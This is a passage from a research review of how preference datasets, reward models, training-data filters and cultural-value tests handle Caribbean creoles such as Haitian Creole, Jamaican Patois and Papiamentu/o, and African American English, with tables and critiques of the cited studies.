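| Place | Approximate population | Expected in 1,500 | Born there, in PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiti | 12 million | 2.2 | 0 |
| Jamaica | 2.8 million | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guyana | 0.8 million | 0.15 | 1 |
| Aruba, Curaçao and Bonaire | 0.3 million | 0.05 | 0 |

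Relative to their shares of the world's population, PRISM has too few Haitians but more than enough Jamaicans and Guyanese. A random sample of 1,500 people from around the world would include no Jamaicans about 60 per cent of the time. Researchers would need to sample roughly 300,000 people to expect 100 Jamaicans.

Even those 100 would hardly affect a reward model trained on everyone's choices together, because the Bradley-Terry formula does not separate their choices from those of the other 299,900 people. Anyone building a dataset meant to represent Jamaicans has to recruit them deliberately and record which judgments are theirs.

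### Five countries and more languages

The Community Alignment dataset is more multilingual than PRISM, with about two-thirds of its comparisons of model responses in languages other than English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, then collected the comparisons in the same five countries. The median participant completed 26 conversations, against 6 in PRISM, so researchers can learn much more about each person's preferences.

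The dataset can support training for a single large country. *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset of preferences about values, extracted 53,988 rows from its Indian participants and 32,648 from its Brazilian participants, counting only conversations that participants started themselves. Some Caribbean creole speakers may have taken part, because the United States has a large Haitian population and Guadeloupe and Martinique belong to France. But they would have judged replies in English or French, as residents of the United States or France.

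When a model writes several responses to the same request, they tend to be alike, and a person with unusual preferences may find nothing to choose between. Community Alignment therefore uses responses that were deliberately made to differ from one another. This approach would also be useful for creoles. If a Jamaican sends a message in Patois and all four replies are in standard English, choosing the best one cannot show whether that person would have liked a reply in Patois, so the options need to include one.

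### What the laboratories disclosed

Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with five early projects in which OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind collected human feedback and described the people who gave it.

| Project | People who gave details | Countries of residence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summarising text (2020) | 21 | 60% United States, 7% United Kingdom, 7% Philippines, four others |
| OpenAI, following instructions (2022) | 19 | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% United States, seven others |
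| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant (2022) | 28 | All United States |
| Anthropic, provoking harmful replies (2022) | 115 | All United States |
| DeepMind, improving a dialogue agent (2022) | 533 | All United Kingdom |

None of the countries named is in the Caribbean, and the groups were small. The 28 people in the third row supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback for Anthropic's assistant, and only one of them identified as Black. Anthropic later released data from that project as HH-RLHF, which many researchers have used. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded part of HH-RLHF and part of the data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. It found that both parts were effectively all in English.

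These figures may not describe the people whose judgments train current chatbots. OpenAI's instruction project had already hired mostly outside the United States and Britain, and companies now also have models do some of the judging. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that most preference datasets still come with little information about who supplied the choices. Nothing in these records suggests that a company hired hundreds of Haitians, though one could have done so without disclosing it.

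### How much dialect is left in the training text

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it may already handle a dialect badly before it learns from any human choices. The best evidence concerns African American English. *Data Caricatures* used a classifier to look for this dialect in 12 large, mostly English collections of training text. The table shows the share of documents that the classifier labelled African American English in some of those collections.

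| Collection | Filtering | Share of documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RedPajama-v2 | Relatively little | 0.18% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | Some | 0.11% |
| C4 | The same, plus the list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Keeps educational pages only | 0.0009% |

The two versions of C4 give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the banned-word list, which removed over a third of the dialect documents, while the other collections also differ in their sources. All the shares are probably too high, because when three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of African American English in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had picked. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

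The study also ran 16 automatic filters on web pages in both varieties, and 13 were more likely to discard the African American English. Two of the three exceptions were trained partly on Wikipedia as an example of good text. So differing from Wikipedia is not enough to get a dialect page discarded, which weakens one reason to expect filters to remove Jamaican.

Much of the surviving text was a poor guide to how people talk. About 12 per cent of the documents from C4 shared long runs of words with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers thought about half of the texts containing dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Jamaican may have a similar problem, since much of the Jamaican that foreigners write down comes from songs.

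The classifier mislabelled creoles in the sample. It labelled a passage of Hawai'i Creole as African American English, and another of the study's examples, which contains the words "Catch am, catch am!", looks like Nigerian Pidgin. The classifier had no label for either language. A developer who used such a classifier to add more African American English to the training text could accidentally add an unknown amount of Jamaican.

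### Reward models and African American English

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each request with a better and a worse reply. A reward model is right if it gives the better reply the higher score. The team produced a version in African American English by applying ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules to both the requests and the replies.

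The 17 models were right 70 to 89 per cent of the time on the original text. All of them did worse on the dialect version, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12.

Some of the new errors would teach a chatbot to give harmful help or to refuse harmless requests. For "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored the reply "1234" above a refusal, though it had ranked the standard versions correctly. Another scored a refusal above practical advice when the user asked how to "kill the lights" in a room. That request was worded the same in both versions, so only the dialect of the replies can have changed the result.

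However, the rules sometimes produced text that nobody would write. In one reply, *euthanize* became "ufenize" and *information* became "infermation". A reward model that gives such text a lower score may be penalizing the misspellings. The 4-point drop is therefore an estimate for a rough imitation of African American English, and the drop for real speakers could be smaller.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of standard and dialect versions of a reply to the same request. All 17 models gave the standard version a higher score, even when the request was in dialect. The average advantage ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations for dialect requests and from 0.39 to 0.96 for standard ones, so writing the request in dialect reduced the penalty on dialect replies only slightly. Training a chatbot on such scores would teach it to answer everyone in standard English. GPT-3.5 did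 much the same with the Jamaican letters, although its pretraining could also explain that.

The results were mixed for text written by people. The team scored 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in African American English and standard English. On average, six reward models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. This doesn't refute the first result, because tweets with no request before them are unusual input for a reward model. But the evidence for a consistent penalty came almost entirely from text generated by rules.

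### From the tokenizer to the gradients

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) follows African American English through every stage of building a language model. Its main test set has 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each in standard English and in a version by speakers of African American English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step.

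| Model | Standard English | African American English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 |

Every model Yang tested did worse in the dialect, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 8.9 to 12.0 per cent, an increase of about a third.

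One possible cause of the errors was the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before a model processes it. It keeps common words whole and splits unfamiliar ones, so *building* is one piece while *buildin'* may become three. African American English needed slightly more pieces per word than standard English with every tokenizer tested. To test whether this caused the errors, Yang made nine models process both versions one character at a time. If it did, the gap in accuracy should have closed. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five.

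This rules out fixing the problem by changing only how a finished model splits Patois. The tokenizer may still contribute, because the models learned from text split in the usual way.

Yang then turned to pretraining and measured gradients. A gradient is the set of small adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. Gradients that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and those that point in unrelated directions have a similarity of about 0. The same problem written in two dialects might be expected to produce nearly the same adjustments, since the content is identical.

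| Pair of texts | Average similarity of gradients |
| --- | --- |
| Two different problems, both in standard English | 0.57 |
| A problem and a copy with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| A problem and a copy with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| A problem in standard and African American English | 0.35 |

Changing the dialect altered the gradients more than changing the problem did. Yang concludes that the content is harder for models to learn from in dialect. A more cautious reading is that the gradients mostly reflect wording, because the model is learning to predict the next piece of text and two test problems in standard English share many stock phrases. Yang measured the gradients of models that had already finished pretraining and did not train any, so the result can't show when the difference arose.

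Even so, it is relevant to whether a model can learn facts in English and use them in Jamaican. If training on an English text and training on its dialect version move a model in such different directions, what it learns from one may only partly transfer to the other. The accuracy scores are consistent with this. The models scored about 3.1 points lower on African American English, but at most 1.2 points lower on text with typing errors or text translated into other languages.

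### A penalty that changes direction

To test reward models, Yang kept the correct answer the same and changed only the dialect of the problem. Ten models from three developers scored the answer with each version of the problem. A reward model that responded only to content would give both versions the same score.

Five of the ten reward models gave higher scores on average when the problem was in standard English, three when it was in African American English, and two showed no clear difference. The direction also varied by task. Averaged over all ten models, scores were 0.43 points higher for standard English on programming, but higher for African American English by 0.08 on logic and 0.14 on planning. The small difference on mathematics could be chance. All the differences between tasks were small compared with the ordinary spread of scores. Further training could also reverse the result.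 A reward model built on the basic version of Llama 8B gave scores 0.41 higher for standard English, while one built on the version trained to follow instructions gave scores 0.19 higher for African American English.

Yang also had the reward models score single words as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, generally scored higher than words found only in the standard ones. This may be weak evidence about how the models treat dialect, since the standard list included *Calculate* and *regardless*, which are strange answers in any variety.

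Taken together, the two studies look like this:

| Study | What changed | Who wrote the dialect | Reward models that scored standard English higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mire and colleagues | The reply | Rules | 17 of 17 |
| Mire and colleagues | A text with no request | People | 6 of 17 |
| Yang | The request | People | 5 of 10 |

The 2026 results qualify the earlier finding. Yang didn't test replies in dialect, so the pressure to answer in standard English may be as consistent as Mire and colleagues found. But for dialect written by people, neither study found a penalty that was consistent across models. Both found that changing the dialect shifts scores even when the meaning stays the same.

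An unpredictable bias is harder to correct than a steady one. If every reward model scored dialect half a point too low, a developer could add half a point back. When the bias reverses between programming and planning, the same correction would make some scores worse. We can infer from these studies that reward models are likely to mis-score Jamaican, but not whether the scores will be too high or too low.

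### Higher scores for languages with less text

Haitian Creole and Papiamentu/o are less likely to be mistaken for faulty English, so a different study is more relevant to them. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, July 2026) tested eight automated evaluators on the same requests and replies in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four were reward models, and the other four were chat models instructed to rate each reply from 1 to 5.

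The evaluators tended to give higher scores to languages they handle less well. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top for nearly every evaluator, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom. Among the chat models, the gap between languages was 0.4 to 0.5 points. For the reward models, the less text a language has on the web, the higher its scores tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.81). Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

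The usual test for reward models can't detect this because it only checks which of two replies scored higher, and that order stays the same if a language raises both scores equally. This becomes a problem when a developer sets one cut-off score for all languages. With a common cut-off, one reward model accepted 23 per cent of safety-related replies in English and 67 per cent in Ukrainian, although it ranked pairs fairly well in both. One poor reply, which accepted the premise that free speech leads to hate speech, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the filter would have rejected it only in English.

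Zhou and colleagues suspected that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. Languages that were harder for the underlying models to predict did get higher scores. But uncertainty didn't account for all of the difference between languages, and within a single language, conversational replies that were harder to predict usually scored lower.

Setting a separate cut-off for each language reduced the differences in acceptance by about 61 per cent. But a program must identify the language first, which is a problem for anyone who mixes languages. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a common language identifier labelled 44 per cent of the mixed prompts as English. Applying the English cut-off to the mixed prompts raised acceptance from 50 to 75 per cent. Zhou and colleagues present this as a possible attack, but a Haitian in Miami who normally mixes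 Creole and English could cause the same error unintentionally.

### When a model judges creole

Haitian Creole was not among the 23 languages. If the pattern extends to it, a developer who has a model write thousands of Haitian Creole replies and keeps those above a fixed score will keep more bad ones than in English or French. The same bias could affect safety tests that relied on model judges, including those by Nawal and colleagues and by Azime and colleagues. If those judges were too generous, the real gaps between English and the other languages are wider than the published ones. But Haitian Creole has much less text than Hindi or Hebrew, and the pattern might not hold where an evaluator barely understands the language.

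The two lines of research suggest opposite results for Jamaican. A reward model might raise the score of a Patois reply, as it does for a language with little text, or lower it, as Mire and colleagues' models did for African American English. The direction could depend on spelling. A Guyanese reply might gain points when written in the phonemic Cave-GLU system but lose points when the same words are spelled closer to English.

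No one appears to have tested a reward model on a Caribbean creole, so these are guesses. Such a test would not be expensive. Jamaican speakers could write a good and a bad reply to each of a few hundred requests, with versions in Patois, in an intermediate (mesolectal) variety and in standard English. Researchers would then check how often the model scores the good reply higher within each variety, and how much the same reply's score changes between varieties.

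## Cultural knowledge and value judgments compared with those of Caribbean people

A chatbot may correctly state that Haitians eat pumpkin soup on 1 January, the anniversary of their independence, but portray every Haitian in its stories as poor and brave. It may also portray Haitians well but recommend settling a family quarrel in a way most of them would find wrong. Researchers therefore need separate tests of a model's cultural knowledge, its portrayal of the people and whether its value judgments match theirs.

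There is now a direct test of language models' cultural knowledge and portrayal in Haitian Creole. Evidence about values is much more limited, and no test of knowledge, portrayal or values appears to exist in Jamaican, Papiamentu/o or Guyanese Creole.

### Filling a blank in Haitian Creole

*Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (Christelle Clervilsson and Yanzhu Guo, September 2026) tests models on fill-in-the-blank sentences that native speakers wrote in Haitian Creole. The answers belong to seven categories: food, music groups, types of music, festivals, political figures and heroes, authors, and places.

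Some sentences mention Haiti, such as one translated as "Today is January first, ___ will be cooked in every Haitian house". Others contain no clue to the country, such as one in which the speaker asks for an opinion on a meal and adds "I made a ___".

Marking the answers required lists of Haitian dishes, festivals and so on. Wikidata, a public database of facts, had only one usable dish and five types of music, so Clervilsson and Guo relied on it only for authors and places. Native speakers compiled the other lists with help from community members. The two researchers then calculated four measures:

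| Measure | Sentences used | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | Those that mention Haiti | Answers on the Haitian list / all answers |
| Bias | Those with no hint of a country | Answers not on the Haitian list / all answers |
| Diversity | Those that mention Haiti | Different listed answers / all listed answers given |
| Variation | Those that mention Haiti | Different answers to one sentence / 10 attempts |

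To see how they work, suppose a model fills in each of the two sentences above ten times, and the food list contains *soup joumou* (pumpkin soup) and *griyo* (fried pork), each in one spelling.

| Answer | January sentence | "I made a ___" | On the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| soup joumou | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| griyo | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| griot (same dish, French spelling) | 1 | 1 | No |
| diri (rice) | 1 | 1 | No |
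| spaghetti | 0 | 3 | No |
| pizza | 1 | 3 | No |

For the January sentence, seven of the ten answers are on the list, so specificity is 0.7. Any listed food counts, even fried pork, which is not the dish that marks the day, so only five of the answers are right. For the other sentence, eight of the ten answers are not on the list, so bias is 0.8. Only the three pizzas are clearly foreign, since *griot* is a Haitian dish, rice is everyday food in Haiti, and many Haitians eat spaghetti for breakfast.

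The real lists included some alternative names, and Clervilsson and Guo adjusted spelling variants by hand where they could, so their scores should be less distorted than these. They acknowledge that such decisions matter. When they removed recurring food answers that were wrong or ambiguous, specificity fell substantially for both models they tested.

### Medium Mistral, large Mistral and French

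The two models were the medium and large versions of Mistral, made by the French company Mistral. Clervilsson and Guo chose them because Mistral's models wrote the most coherent Haitian Creole of the systems they tried. Variation was low for both, but the medium model had higher specificity in most categories, especially food, authors and music groups, and usually lower bias. When a sentence gave no hint of a country, the large model's answers in several categories were almost all non-Haitian.

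The large model generally scored higher on diversity, which Clervilsson and Guo interpret as drawing on a broader range of Haitian answers. The score doesn't establish this, because it is the number of different listed answers divided by the total number of listed answers a model gave. In the January example, two different listed answers out of seven give a diversity of 0.29. A model that gave ten answers, only one of them listed, would score the maximum of 1. The large model gave fewer listed answers, so its diversity score could be higher even if its range of Haitian answers was narrower.

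The medium model was weakest on festivals and places. It often used French names for places, such as *Port-au-Prince* for *Potoprens* and *Jacmel* for *Jakmel*. A Haitian reader would recognise either form, so the problem is the language of the names rather than the model's knowledge of geography.

The researchers also translated prompts into French and tested the medium model on French food, music groups and places. It generally did better on French culture, and the gap was much larger for places than for food. Music groups were an exception, as its answers in Haitian Creole showed no measurable bias, while its French answers sometimes included BTS, a South Korean group.

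The comparison is uneven because ChatGPT produced the French lists of food and music groups, while people compiled the Haitian ones. The paper also reports translating only the sentences with no hint of a country, but it defines specificity using the sentences that mention one, so it is unclear what the French specificity scores measure. The French advantage is plausible, but these results don't reliably show how large it is.

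### Stories about Haitian and French characters

To study portrayal, Clervilsson and Guo had the medium model write 500-word stories in Haitian Creole about a day in a character's life. The prompt gave the character's name and nationality, a dish they ate, or a music group they listened to. The same model then picked five adjectives for each story. The researchers compared how often each adjective occurred in the Haitian and French sets to find the adjectives most characteristic of each set. The table lists some of these adjectives in translation.

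| Cue in the instruction | Haitian | French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and nationality | hardworking, resilient, generous, modest | melancholic, reserved, methodical, independent |
| Food | resourceful, greedy, weak, desperate | delicate, nostalgic, gourmet, melancholic |
| Music group | hardworking, joyful, determined, strong | melancholic, dreamy, sensitive, calm |

In one story, a Haitian named Wilson washes with water from a container, then puts on a worn-out shirt and broken shoes. In another, a Frenchman named Hugo wakes with a slight headache after watching a film the night before, and drinks black coffee without sugar.

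Clervilsson and Guo argue that flattering words such as *resilient* can still form a stereotype when the stories keep pairing them with hardship. This is convincing, because a test that only counted positive and negative words would rate many of these stories as favourable to Haitians. They also conclude that French characters had a broader range of identities. The adjectives support this less clearly. *Melancholic* is characteristic of the French characters under all three cues, so Mistral's stories seem to stereotype the French too.

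Many Haitians are poor, so one story about a poor Haitian is not a false portrayal, but repeating that portrayal across stories is a problem. Stories that Haitians write about an ordinary day would be a fairer benchmark than stories about French characters.

The study has further limits. Mistral both wrote the stories and described them, so its associations could have affected the result twice. The four people who annotated the Haitian answers came from one researcher's personal network, and three were born in Port-au-Prince, so the lists may omit dishes and festivals from elsewhere in Haiti. The full tests covered only one family of models, and they don't show how the strongest chatbots of 2026 portray Haitians.

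### Comparing a model's values with a survey

Researchers can't compile a list of correct value judgments, so they usually compare a model's answers with responses to an opinion survey. The World Values Survey interviews representative samples in many countries about religion, family, politics and morals. Researchers put the same questions to a model and measure how much its answers differ from those of a country's respondents.

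Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used ten questions, including how important God is and whether abortion is justifiable. A standard method combines the answers into two scores. One runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Each country and each model then has a position on a map, and the distance between them is:

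d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

When told only to answer as an average human being, GPT-4o gave answers that were a distance of 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Naming the country in the instruction reduced the average distance across 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43 for Finland.

The World Values Survey interviewed people in Haiti and in Trinidad and Tobago during the period Tao and colleagues cover, and their supplementary data give the distance between the models' values and those of each country on the map. These distances are probably the closest thing to a direct comparison between a model's values and those of Caribbean people. They would not show how the models answer in a creole, because Tao and colleagues asked all the questions in English.

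Developers can easily try naming the country as a fix. However, including the nationality in its instructions led Mistral to write stories of hardship, so the same cue might bring a model's survey answers closer to those of Haitians while making its portrayal of them more stereotyped.

### Online text and surveyed values

The amount of text online in a language seems to affect how well a model reproduces its speakers' values. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, tested 21 pairs of a country and a language, none of them Caribbean. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 94 questions from the World Values Survey in each language, with an instruction to answer as a citizen of the country. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that average:

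|model's answer − survey average| / survey average ≥ 0.5

The rule depends on which way the scale runs. If the average is 4 out of 10 and the model answers 6, the difference of 2 is half the average, so the answer counts as an error. If the same question ran from 10 to 1, the average would be 7 and the model's answer 5. The difference would still be 2, but that is only 29 per cent of 7, so the answer would pass.

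When tested on its knowledge of values, GPT-4o had an error rate over five times higher for the languages with the least text than for those with the most. Kazemi and colleagues measured text by each language's share of websites, on a logarithmic scale. That share explained 44 per cent of the variance between languages in GPT-4o's error rates and 72 per cent in GPT-4 Turbo's.

With only 21 pairs, the 44 per cent is imprecise, and a standard 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 10 to 72 per cent. The weaker link is not purely an improvement, because GPT-4o got better in languages with little text but worse in some with a lot, particularly American English.

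Some of the correlation could also come from GPT-4o leaning towards American answers. The languages with few websites, such as Shona, Hausa and Amharic, are mostly spoken in countries whose values may differ most from those of the United States, so such a lean would cause the highest errors in the same places. The data can't easily separate this effect from that of a lack of text.

Haitian Creole presumably has a tiny share of the world's websites, so by this reasoning GPT-4o would reproduce Haitian values badly. But GPT-4o did better for Swahili and Hindi than their share of websites predicted. Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because English is widely used in Kenya and India. Jamaicans also write a great deal in English, so a model could learn something about Jamaican opinion without reading much Patois. A model might likewise learn about Haitian opinion from French sources, but mostly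 the opinions of Haitians who write in French.

### Better language skills, same values

A model that writes better Haitian Creole will not necessarily give more Haitian answers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, studied this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked models, in the language being tested and without naming a country, to imagine ten random people giving their views on a topic, instead of asking for the models' own opinions. Another model labelled each imagined view as for or against. They then ranked the topics by the share in favour and compared that ranking with one from survey data.

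Rystrøm and colleagues tested three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched the surveyed values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only for English. In Danish and Portuguese there was no significant link, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched worse. Three models per company are too few to settle how language skill relates to matching people's values, but the OpenAI results show that the two need not improve together.

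The models' answers were also unstable. When the researchers reworded questions on the same topic, the models' answers agreed with one another much less than resampled survey answers did. A model's stability was a better predictor of how well it matched the survey than its language skill was. The best match was a correlation of only about 0.4. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell likewise argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that evaluations of cultural alignment are unreliable. A single round of questions in Haitian Creole would therefore show very little about a model's cultural alignment.

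When writing in English, all the models matched American values better than the combined values of English-speaking countries. Five of the six also matched American values better than local ones in Dutch, and three did in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. A team led by Mohammad Atari found that translating survey questions into Spanish and using newer models hardly changed the Western slant of the answers, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

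Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that improving a model's skill in a language may bring its values closer to those of the language's speakers up to a certain level, beyond which other factors matter more. Models may still be below that level in Haitian Creole. If so, better training in the language could bring their values closer to those of Haitians until they reach it. This is a guess based on four European languages that models already handle well.

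The kind of text may matter too, since much of the available text in Haitian Creole and Papiamentu/o is religious. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, trained a small language model on 2,000 sentences from one of several sources and checked how many of its answers to survey questions changed. Text from the Bible or the Quran changed 9 to 43 per cent of the answers, depending on the languages, compared with 7 to 35 per cent for Wikipedia and news text. The ranges overlap so much that the religious content was probably not the main cause. Learning Haitian Creole from the Gospels need not make a model noticeably more religious, although nobody seems to have tested this on a large model.

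### Which Caribbean people the surveys cover

The AmericasBarometer, a survey of political and social attitudes run by the LAPOP laboratory at Vanderbilt University, covers more of the Caribbean than the World Values Survey does. The table shows the number of people interviewed in three rounds, according to the technical reports LAPOP (2014), LAPOP (2022) and LAPOP (2023).

| Country | World Values Survey | AmericasBarometer 2014 | AmericasBarometer 2021 | AmericasBarometer 2023 |
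| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiti | 2015–16 | 1,512 | 3,088 | 1,611 |
| Jamaica | None found | 1,506 | 3,121 | 1,521 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2006 and 2010 | 4,207 | Not included | 1,660 |
| Guyana | None found | 1,558 | 3,011 | Not included |
| Suriname | None found | 4,000 | Not included | 1,539 |
| Belize | None found | 1,534 | Not included | 1,550 |

The years for Trinidad and Tobago come from two entries in the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue, *World Values Survey 2006* and *World Values Survey 2010* (2021). None of the three AmericasBarometer rounds included Aruba, Curaçao, Bonaire, Guadeloupe or Martinique, so there is no obvious survey benchmark for a model's values in Papiamentu/o.

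The AmericasBarometer's samples of about 1,500 people per country usually have a margin of error of around 2.5 percentage points. They are far larger than the Caribbean samples in the preference datasets. PRISM, for example, had one Jamaican and no Haitians. No study appears to have compared a model's answers with the survey's Caribbean results, even though the data are free to download.

Nearly all the Haitians surveyed answered in their own language. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2015-2016, Wave 6* (2021) lists 1,991 of the 1,996 Haitian interviews under "Creoles and Pidgins" and the other five under Spanish. The LAPOP (2014) questionnaire for Haiti lists Creole as its only language, and LAPOP's *AmericasBarometer 2023 Haiti Questionnaire* (2023) is also in Haitian Creole.

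Background material for the 2008 AmericasBarometer mentions only English versions of the survey for the English-speaking Caribbean. An interviewer in Kingston may well explain a question in Patois, but there seems to be no standard Patois wording that researchers could give to a model. They would have to write their own, then check that Jamaicans answered it and the English version similarly.

Even with a Haitian Creole questionnaire, some questions are hard to compare. The Haitian research team described its difficulties in the World Values Survey's *Methodological questionnaire* (2010), a standard form. Most people didn't know the concept of euthanasia, so interviewers asked about helping someone with a fatal illness to kill themselves. "Spoiling" oneself was reworded as buying things one doesn't really need. The team never found a good translation for a question about avoiding fares on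 public transport, did not trust the answers and offered to have them removed.

A researcher who translated the English questionnaire with a language model would therefore be asking the model a different question from the one Haitians answered, and a resulting difference in answers could be mistaken for a difference in values. Kazemi and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere. For example, the Hausa version of one question used a word for "terrorism" where the English version had "crime".

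A close match with survey answers isn't always desirable. A model that gave every Haitian the average Haitian answer would ignore disagreement within the country, and some majority views may harm a minority.

### Moral dilemmas in Haitian Creole

At least one large test of moral judgments includes Haitian Creole. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should save. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human answers. The dilemmas test six preferences, such as saving more lives over fewer, the young over the old, or people over pets.

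For each preference, the researchers calculated the share of cases in which the model saved the first group, and did the same for people. The misalignment score combines the six differences:

misalignment = √(sum of (human share − model share)²)

The score can range from 0 to √6, or about 2.45, and lower is better. Across all languages, Llama 3.1 70B had the best score, 0.55, and GPT-4o Mini had the worst, 1.45, largely because it tended to give the same verdict every time on questions that divided people.

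The test has 460 dilemmas in each of 107 languages, all from Google Translate. Online workers rated the translations in 44 languages, but not in Haitian Creole. The list matching countries to languages also omits Haiti, presumably because fewer than 100 Haitians took part in the original experiment. It assigns Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago to English and Martinique to French. The study therefore cannot compare models' verdicts in Haitian Creole with those of Haitians, and although it includes Jamaicans' verdicts, it has no dilemmas in Patois.

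Jin and colleagues also sorted the languages into four groups according to the verdicts each model gave in them. Haitian Creole and French fell into the same group for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, the three models with published groupings. But the groups were large, and Vietnamese, Latvian and Chinese were also with French all three times, so the result doesn't show that the models treat Haitian Creole as a kind of French.

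The study found almost no link between a language's number of speakers and how well models matched human verdicts in that language. This does not necessarily contradict Kazemi and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Hindi has about 350 million native speakers but is used on only 0.04 per cent of websites, so a model could do badly in languages with little text without doing badly in languages with few speakers. The study's dilemmas also concern choices that hardly anyone faces, so the results may be a poor guide to how a model would judge a dispute over family land in Haiti.

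### Changing only the dialect of a moral question

A brief search found no test that compared a model's verdicts on the same moral dilemma presented in two dialects. Jin and colleagues list support for dialects as future work.

The nearest evidence concerns sentiment, or whether a post sounds positive or negative. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compared the labels that six models gave to posts in African American English with those they gave to standard English versions. Because translation can change a post's meaning, the study also translated the standard versions back into the dialect and checked which posts kept their original label. Depending on the model, 13 to 48 per cent of those posts still received a different label in standard English. Dialect can therefore change how a model interprets a message's tone, which could affect a moral verdict, but a sentiment label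 is not a judgment of right and wrong.

The trials in which models convicted more defendants for tweets in African American English tested judgments about speakers rather than acts, but the two are hard to separate. Kondapally and colleagues note that in their own ratings, too, a judgment of a text's content is difficult to separate from assumptions about its dialect. If a Jamaican describes a quarrel in Patois and the model's answer favors the other person, the answer may reflect disapproval of what the user did or lower trust in Patois speakers.

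A test could reduce this problem by having the narrator describe other people. Suppose a woman abroad sends money to repair her mother's roof, and her brother spends it on his daughter's school fees. Jamaican writers could tell the story in Patois, in an intermediate (mesolectal) variety and in standard English, wording each version in several ways. Researchers would first have the model restate the facts, to check comprehension, and then ask it whether the brother acted wrongly.

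The different wordings are essential because models can change their verdicts even when the dialect stays the same. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased their dilemmas five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five answers agreed in only about 76 per cent of cases. The results would show an effect of dialect only if verdicts changed more between varieties than between wordings of the same variety. The researchers would also need to ask Jamaicans to judge each version, since people may answer differently in Patois and in English.

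## How creole speakers use chatbots and what they say they want

How well a chatbot handles a creole matters only if people write to it in that language, or would if it worked better. For *Beyond Bilingual* (November 2026), Annika Bush and colleagues had 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba chat with a language model. Most of the students speak the creole Papiamentu/o with their families and friends, but they wrote to the chatbot mainly in English.

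### Two short chats in Curaçao and Aruba

People on both islands commonly use Papiamentu/o, Dutch, English and Spanish. In Curaçao, Papiamentu is the main language at home for 79 per cent of people and English for 4 per cent.

Each student had two five-minute conversations, one about their studies and career plans and one about local food and traditions. Eighteen students talked to GPT-5.5, and the other 24 talked to Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Both models always opened in English. The researchers told the students they could answer in any language and switch whenever they liked, and instructed the models to reply in the language of each new message.

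The table shows the average share of a student's messages in each pair of languages. The p-value, corrected for running several tests, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conversation had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Students | Languages | University chat | Food and culture chat | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 42 | Dutch or English | 78.1% | 67.4% | 0.056 |
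| All 42 | Papiamentu/o or Spanish | 14.9% | 23.6% | 0.081 |
| 18 with GPT-5.5 | Papiamentu/o or Spanish | 2.8% | 22.4% | 0.043 |
| 24 with Llama 4 | Papiamentu/o or Spanish | 23.9% | 24.5% | 1.000 |

The rise from 15 to 24 per cent is therefore suggestive at best, and it came almost entirely from the GPT-5.5 group. This does not show that GPT-5.5 encouraged students to use Papiamentu/o, because which model a student used depended on the session they attended. The two groups may have differed from the start, and their first conversations suggest they did.

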